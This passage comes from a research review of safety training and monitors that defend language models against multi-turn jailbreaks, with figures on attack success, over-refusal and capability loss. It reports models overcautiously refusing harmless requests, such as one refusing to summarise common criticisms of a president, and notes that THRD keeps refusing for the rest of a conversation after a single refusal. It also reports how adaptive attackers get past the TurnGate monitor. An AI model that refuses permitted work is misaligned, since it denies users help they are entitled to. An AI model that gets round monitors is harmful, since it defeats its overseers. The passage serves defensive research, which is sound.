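The first term is SFT on the refusal, but the model's input is the prompt followed by the first few tokens of the harmful answer, $y_{l,<k}$, with the cut-off $k$ chosen at random. The model is therefore trained to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. This term doesn't weaken as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer and weakens as that probability falls.

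A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for a refusal. It sets each token's weight by comparing the token's probability under a safety-trained model with its probability under the reference model. At the simplest setting, the weight is the ratio of the two, so if "cannot" has a probability of 0.6 under the safety-trained model and 0.3 under the reference model, its weight is 2. Both methods also include SFT on ordinary instructions to protect capability.

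DOOR corrects the imbalance between the two replies but still suppresses the harmful one as a whole. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, DOOR lowered MMLU accuracy only from 67.8% to 67.2% and left refusals on XSTest at about 5.4%, but the mean success rate of the seven multi-turn attacks was 61.3%, slightly higher than before tuning. With W-DOOR, the mean success rate was 59.3%, and refusals on XSTest rose to 11.8%. The 400 single-turn training pairs may have been too few for these methods.

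### Token-level TRACE and its gradient penalty

Li and colleagues' own method, token-level TRACE, uses the same 400 pairs but treats the tokens within each reply differently. To find the tokens that matter in a refusal, it compares the original model with a copy from which someone has removed the ability to refuse. Each token's score $r_j$ is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models. The method then adds a share of the later scores:

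$$G_j=r_j+\lambda\,G_{j+1}$$

If $\lambda=0.5$ and the tokens of "I cannot help" score 0.6, 1.0 and 0, their totals are 1.1, 1.0 and 0. "I" now has a slightly higher total than "cannot" because it leads to the refusal. Training raises a token's probability more strongly when its total is high.

The method selects up to ten positions in the harmful reply where the token has gained the most probability relative to the original model. At each position, it acts on both that token and likely alternatives, so that the model doesn't merely rephrase the harmful answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this selection does not identify harmful text as such, and that the alternatives may include safe words.

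The weighting of the refusal matters most for safety. When Li and colleagues removed it, the mean attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27.1% to 50.4%. Acting on selected positions in the harmful reply also helped, since the rate was 38.7% when they instead used a loss that penalises the whole reply.

The same comparison doesn't support the idea that whole-reply losses damage capability. The model scored 67.3% on MMLU with the whole-reply loss and 66.7% with selected positions. On HellaSwag, it scored 78.1% and 78.3%, respectively. The comparison isn't conclusive because the two losses also differ in other ways, but selecting positions brought no visible benefit for capability. Nobody compared the two versions' over-refusal.

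To protect capability without retain data, Li and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRACE}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}\rVert_2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ is the safety loss described above, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a plain training step, the weights move by the learning rate times the gradient, so a smaller gradient moves them less. Li and colleagues prove that this also limits how much the model's output on any harmless prompt can change in one step.

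In practice, they calculate a second gradient at a point a short distance away (they call this distance the radius) and update the weights with a mixture of 10% of the original gradient and 90% of the second. They also use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so a smaller gradient doesn't guarantee a smaller step. The proof therefore motivates the method but does not cover the training they ran.

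The table shows their results on Llama-3.1-8B for different radii. The default is 0.05, and a larger radius also means a larger $\lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}$.

| Radius | Mean multi-turn ASR (%) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 59.9 | 67.8 | 79.1 | 5.5 |
| No penalty | 20.9 | 65.4 | 75.4 | Not reported |
| 0.01 | 31.3 | 67.6 | 79.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.02 | 29.4 | 67.6 | 78.8 | Not reported |
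| 0.05 | 27.1 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 17.2 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 66.5 | 78.0 | 22.9 |
| 0.2 | 23.6 | 66.2 | 77.8 | 47.5 |

The penalty reduced the capability loss. Without it, the model scored 1.3 points lower on MMLU and 2.9 points lower on HellaSwag than with the default penalty, and the HellaSwag difference is far too large to be chance. But the penalty also made the model less safe, raising mean ASR from 20.9% to 27.1%. When Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with training on 400 ordinary instructions, both safety and capability were worse, with an ASR of 36.5% and an MMLU score of 66.1%.

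The rest of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty works by limiting how far the weights move. If it did, a stronger penalty should preserve more of the original model's behaviour, but when the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2, MMLU accuracy fell by 1.5 points and refusals almost quadrupled. The second gradient becomes identical to the first as the radius shrinks to zero, so the smallest radius should give results close to those with no penalty. Yet capability changed most between the run with no penalty and the run with the smallest radius. A radius of 0.01 may already be large for this model, or the run without the penalty may have differed in some other way.

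Over-refusal was the main drawback at every radius tested. At the default setting, refusals on XSTest tripled, while MMLU fell by only 1.1 points. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 doubled refusals but lowered ASR by two points. Adding random refusals to the 0.1 model until it refused as often as the 0.2 model would have lowered ASR by about eight points. Nobody measured refusals without the penalty, so we can't tell from these results whether the penalty reduces over-refusal or adds to it.

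Token-level TRACE gave its most encouraging result at the smallest radius. The model's ASR was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR, while it refused about as many harmless prompts (12.2%) and had nearly the same MMLU score. Both methods trained on the same 400 safety pairs, but W-DOOR also used 400 ordinary instructions.

One of the paper's example conversations shows a cost that XSTest would miss. The user asks for common criticisms of political leaders, and the model lists fifteen. The user then asks which of those criticisms people most often make of the current president. The model refuses, on the grounds that such criticism is illegal or harmful. The conversation comes from a set of attacks, so the refusal counts as a successful defence and lowers the ASR.

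### Repeated figures in the TRACE results

Several results in Li and colleagues' tables are the same for models that should differ. All seven multi-turn attacks have the same success rates, to two decimal places, on the untuned Qwen-3.5-27B as on the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. With W-DOOR, the rates on Qwen-3.6-27B match those on Llama-3.1-8B for six of the seven attacks. X-Boundary and two variants of DPO each have the same MHJ rate on Gemma-3-1B as on Qwen-3.5-9B.

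Copying errors are the most likely explanation. They make it impossible to say how much token-level TRACE improved Qwen-3.5-27B, and they weaken the evidence for its lead over other methods in the affected comparisons. None of token-level TRACE's own rows repeats in full.

The Llama results above may be unaffected, but they are less precise than they appear. Li and colleagues describe every figure as a mean of five runs, but in the experiment with different radii, every Crescendo and STAR rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 150, as a single run would produce. They also chose their settings on Llama using the same tests they report, so the method might do worse against new attacks.

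### Which explanations have causal tests

Only the explanation about first words has a direct causal test among the three, and that test concerns safety rather than its costs. When Ma and colleagues changed the decision, the replies to harmful requests also changed. The claim that over-refusal arises in the same place is an inference from how their variants behaved.

The evidence that overlapping representations cause these costs is a weaker test of mechanism, but it bears more directly on whether a different training objective can avoid them. Lu and colleagues changed the training loss to reduce the overlap, and over-refusal fell on three models. However, their evidence for the overlap consists of plots and angle measurements, and the same change also kept harmless representations closer to their original direction, which may explain some of the drop.

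On weight drift, Li and colleagues showed that their penalty preserved capability on one model, but they did not report how far the weights moved with and without it. The effect of the radius is a reason to doubt that drift is the whole explanation.

A different training objective can reduce these costs, even though nobody has established why they arise. Preserving capability has been easier than avoiding over-refusal. In their developers' tests, X-Boundary, Ma and colleagues' method, and token-level TRACE with a small radius all left average capability within about a point of the untuned model. All three still increased over-refusal. Other groups have retested only X-Boundary.

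## Do the costs look the same in larger, reasoning and deployed models?

Most measurements so far come from chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first. Many deployed models are much larger, reason at length before they answer, and are used with separate safety filters.

### Larger models

Lu and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Chat, which has twice as many parameters as the Qwen model in their main tests.

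| Training | ActorAttack ASR (%) | RedQueen ASR (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | PHTest refusals (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 52.0 | 10.0 | 43.6 | 62.7 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 54.5 | 45.0 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| X-Boundary | 25.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 79.5 | 82.2 |

DPO caused little over-refusal on this model, but it also gave little protection. The tuned model refused 16 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, up from 10, an increase that could be due to chance. ActorAttack still succeeded 54.5% of the time, whereas DPO had halved its success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version. Lu and colleagues list a single set of DPO settings, so the larger model may have needed stronger training.

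Even this weak training lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points, or about 200 questions. That drop is too large to be chance, and it is the largest MMLU loss from DPO on any of the four models tested. The model solved 11 more problems on GSM8K and 2 more on HumanEval.

SFT, by contrast, reduced capability less in the larger model. It lowered the three smaller models' GSM8K scores by about three to four points, but the 14-billion-parameter model solved only four fewer problems and did slightly better on HumanEval. Over-refusal did not shrink with size. Refusing at random at the tuned model's XSTest refusal rate would have cut ActorAttack's success rate to about 42%. SFT did worse than that against ActorAttack, but much better against RedQueen.

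The SFT refusal figures may contain an error, because they are identical to circuit breaking's on XSTest and OKTest and nearly identical on the other two tests.

The best measurements of over-refusal in much larger models come from Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They used DPO on Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. They built their dataset, Egida, by rewriting each of 2,949 harmful requests in about twenty jailbreak styles. The attacks are all single prompts, so the results show the side effects of safety tuning on large models but don't measure how well those models resist multi-turn jailbreaks.

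The rejected replies were each model's own harmful answers, and the chosen ones were safe answers from two unrelated small models. On topics and attack styles absent from the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by about 10 to 30 percentage points. The largest training run would have cost about $20 in rented computing time.

With up to about 6,500 pairs, three of the four models refused about as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as before. The fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, was the safest, but its refusal rate rose above 20% with close to 4,000 pairs.

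The same model's average on six capability tests with fixed answers hardly changed, but its score fell sharply on a version of MMLU that requires written answers. That version measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer, so a refusal or a change of style lowers the score even if the model still knows the answer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that over-refusal may explain the drop.

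Both model family and size seemed to affect over-refusal. In longer runs, the small Llama model refused up to 35% of prompts in OR-Bench's full pool and 70% in its hardest subset after training on 50,000 examples. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even after 100,000 examples, but its average score on the fixed-answer tests fell by about 10%. None of the main runs included harmless requests as a control. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against adding them to the training data, although most developers of multi-turn defences do so.

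These results don't show whether safety tuning against multi-turn attacks increases over-refusal in the largest models. Jiang and colleagues tuned Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters against multi-turn attacks and found almost no capability loss, but they did not measure over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal but used no multi-turn attacks.

### Reasoning models

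In a reasoning model, safety tuning could disrupt the chain of thought as well as the reply. Lu and colleagues tested two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. In the table, AIME is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and the direct requests are HarmBench's plainly worded harmful requests.

| Model | Training | ActorAttack ASR (%) | Direct requests answered (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | PHTest refusals (%) | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) |
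|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 83.5 | 55.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | 44.5 | 16.3 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DPO | 67.0 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | X-Boundary | 34.0 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 79.0 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 53.3 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 59.5 | 48.3 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
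| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DPO | 74.0 | 52.9 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | X-Boundary | 43.5 | 20.8 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 53.3 | 50.5 |

The Llama model refused one of 250 harmless XSTest prompts before tuning and 146 after SFT. Its AIME score fell from 50% to 40%, a difference of only three problems, and its GPQA score fell by ten questions. Either drop could be due to chance, but SFT lowered five of the six reasoning and coding scores across the two models and raised none, so a real loss is likely.

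After DPO, the Llama model answered 17.5% of direct harmful requests, down from 55.4%, and its AIME score and XSTest refusals were unchanged. DPO protected the model much less in multi-turn conversations, where ActorAttack still succeeded 67% of the time. On the Qwen model, DPO changed little.

X-Boundary's reported refusal rates are the same for both models on all four tests of over-refusal. This is probably a copying error, so the true rates for at least one model are unknown. Lu and colleagues warn that X-Boundary shortens the models' reasoning, which might affect harder problems. On AIME, the Llama model's output became 15% shorter, but the Qwen model's became 17% longer.

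*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss after tuning three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with five passes of SFT on 1,000 harmful single-turn questions. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every answer has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, a sample from SafeChain, has answers with long reasoning. Each cell gives results before tuning, after DirectRefusal and after SafeChain.

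| Model | GPQA (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 35.4 / 51.5 | 60.4 / 0.8 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 40.4 / 54.5 | 50.7 / 6.3 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 34.9 / 41.4 | 29.5 / 1.2 / 30.5 |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer, but they answered 29 to 46 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, s1.1-32B's score fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. The ordinary chat model it was built from scored 65.2%, so the safety tuning more than cancelled the benefit of its reasoning training.

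The training data probably made the capability loss larger than necessary. The models were trained on the same brief reasoning a thousand times in each pass, with no ordinary problems mixed in, so they may have learned to shorten their reasoning on everything.

SafeChain did less damage but also gave less protection. LIMO-32B answered 16 fewer GPQA questions correctly and became no safer. The DeepSeek model answered only two fewer correctly. Huang and colleagues think its loss may have been small because SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled its own. But its share of harmful answers fell by less than nine percentage points.

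Researchers now call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it in terms of $\mathcal{J}_r$, a model's reasoning performance:

$$\text{safety tax}=\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model's parameters before safety tuning and $\theta$ is its parameters afterwards. With DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B's average over three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, a safety tax of 30.9 points. The tax was 7.1 points with SafeChain. Like the alignment tax, the safety tax does not measure over-refusal.

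*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several later attempts to reduce the loss by changing the data or the training. Two groups built datasets in which the model reasons about safety before it refuses, and another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. A fourth group found that safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. This doesn't necessarily contradict the DirectRefusal result, because DirectRefusal used one fixed text rather than brief reasoning that fits each question.

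*SAVeR$^2$* first uses SFT to teach a model to reason about safety. It then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically. Selecting for difficulty leaves out prompts on which every reply would score the same, which would teach the model little.

These methods reduce the loss of general performance but may not eliminate it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that a slight loss remains after mitigation.

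### Deployed models

Developers of commercial models report safety results in system cards, which they publish with each new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on topics related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. It also reports some worse replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely fixed by changing the system prompt on claude.ai.

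The next version, Mythos 5.1, also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, according to Anthropic. It gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

A model can therefore have low over-refusal even when its developer also tests it against multi-turn misuse. But these results don't isolate how any particular safety data affected capability or over-refusal, because successive models differ in much more than their safety training, and any of those differences could change how often they refuse. To isolate that effect, a developer would have to publish results for the same model with and without the multi-turn safety data.

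The cards may also measure over-refusal only on single prompts, as most of the academic studies do. In another Anthropic card, the section on harmless requests covers single turns, and multi-turn testing has a separate section.

Some refusals that Fable users see come from classifiers, which are separate from the chat model and flag or block dangerous exchanges. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that these classifiers raise fewer false alarms than they did when Fable 5 launched.

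### Defences that leave the weights unchanged

A developer can add a separate monitor without changing the chat model's weights, so the model keeps its knowledge. But the monitor needs computing power for every conversation and can block harmless ones. Three recent systems differ in how much computing power they use and how often they block harmless conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Anthropic's models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage uses little compute and monitors the chat model's internal representations as it generates text. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

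In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) present TurnGate, a four-billion-parameter model that reads the conversation and the chat model's proposed reply before the user sees it. They trained it to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. In the detective novel example, it should let the list of whereabouts through and block only the reply that gives away the ending.

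The third system, *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), comes from a different group than ShallowDefend and requires no training. It uses additional prompts to rate the latest message, look for escalation in the conversation and check the previous reply. A formula combines these judgments into a risk score, which determines whether the model answers normally, answers with restrictions or refuses.

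| System | Harmless use blocked | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | At most 0.05% of real traffic | 3.5% of the previous system's computing cost |
| TurnGate | 16.6% of harmless conversations on sensitive technical topics | A four-billion-parameter model checks every reply |
| THRD | 2.8 points more XSTest refusals on each of two models | 15 to 22 seconds per turn |

The false-alarm rates can't be ranked because they were measured on very different kinds of messages. Most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so a classifier can have a tiny overall refusal rate and still often block harmless chemistry requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their first-stage method flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. The 0.05% refusal rate also includes any harmful requests that the system correctly blocked.

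They compare this rate with the 0.38-point increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the original system. In their own comparison, however, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new system reduced refusals modestly. It reduced the extra compute much more. The original system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the previous generation in the newer comparison added about as much, the new system adds less than 1%.

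TurnGate's figure comes from a test that includes harmless conversations resembling attacks, which most studies of multi-turn tuning lack. These conversations share technical vocabulary with the attacks and also gather information over several turns, but for a safe purpose. The monitor let 83.4% of them finish and failed to stop 17.7% of the attacks in time. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, let 99.8% of the harmless conversations finish but missed 99.8% of the attacks.

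These rates depend heavily on the training topics. A version of TurnGate trained only on chemistry blocked 2.6% of harmless chemistry conversations, while one trained only on cybersecurity blocked 26.1% of them. The monitor was also less effective against an attacker who could react to its decisions. Such an attacker succeeded 26% of the time with one round of attempts and almost 68% with five.

Shen and colleagues describe TurnGate's added delay as negligible. But the monitor can only check a finished reply, so a chat service that normally displays text as the model generates it would have to hold the reply back until the check is done.

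THRD had little effect on capability tests. MMLU fell by 0.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 on Llama-3-8B, and GSM8K fell by 0.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. Each model refused seven more XSTest prompts with THRD. This could be chance, though the developers also tried several versions of one prompt and report the best result for Qwen.

The main concern with THRD is that once it has refused one message, even by mistake, it refuses everything else in that conversation. If each harmless message had a 2% chance of triggering a refusal, about 18% of harmless ten-message conversations would end this way, and a single-prompt test such as XSTest would miss most of the resulting refusals. Ma, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may be too strict for general use.

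A defence can make a model less useful even if it leaves the weights unchanged. In the same tests, an earlier prompt-based defence called SAGE made Llama-3-8B refuse 99.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts and lowered its MMLU score by 11.8 points.
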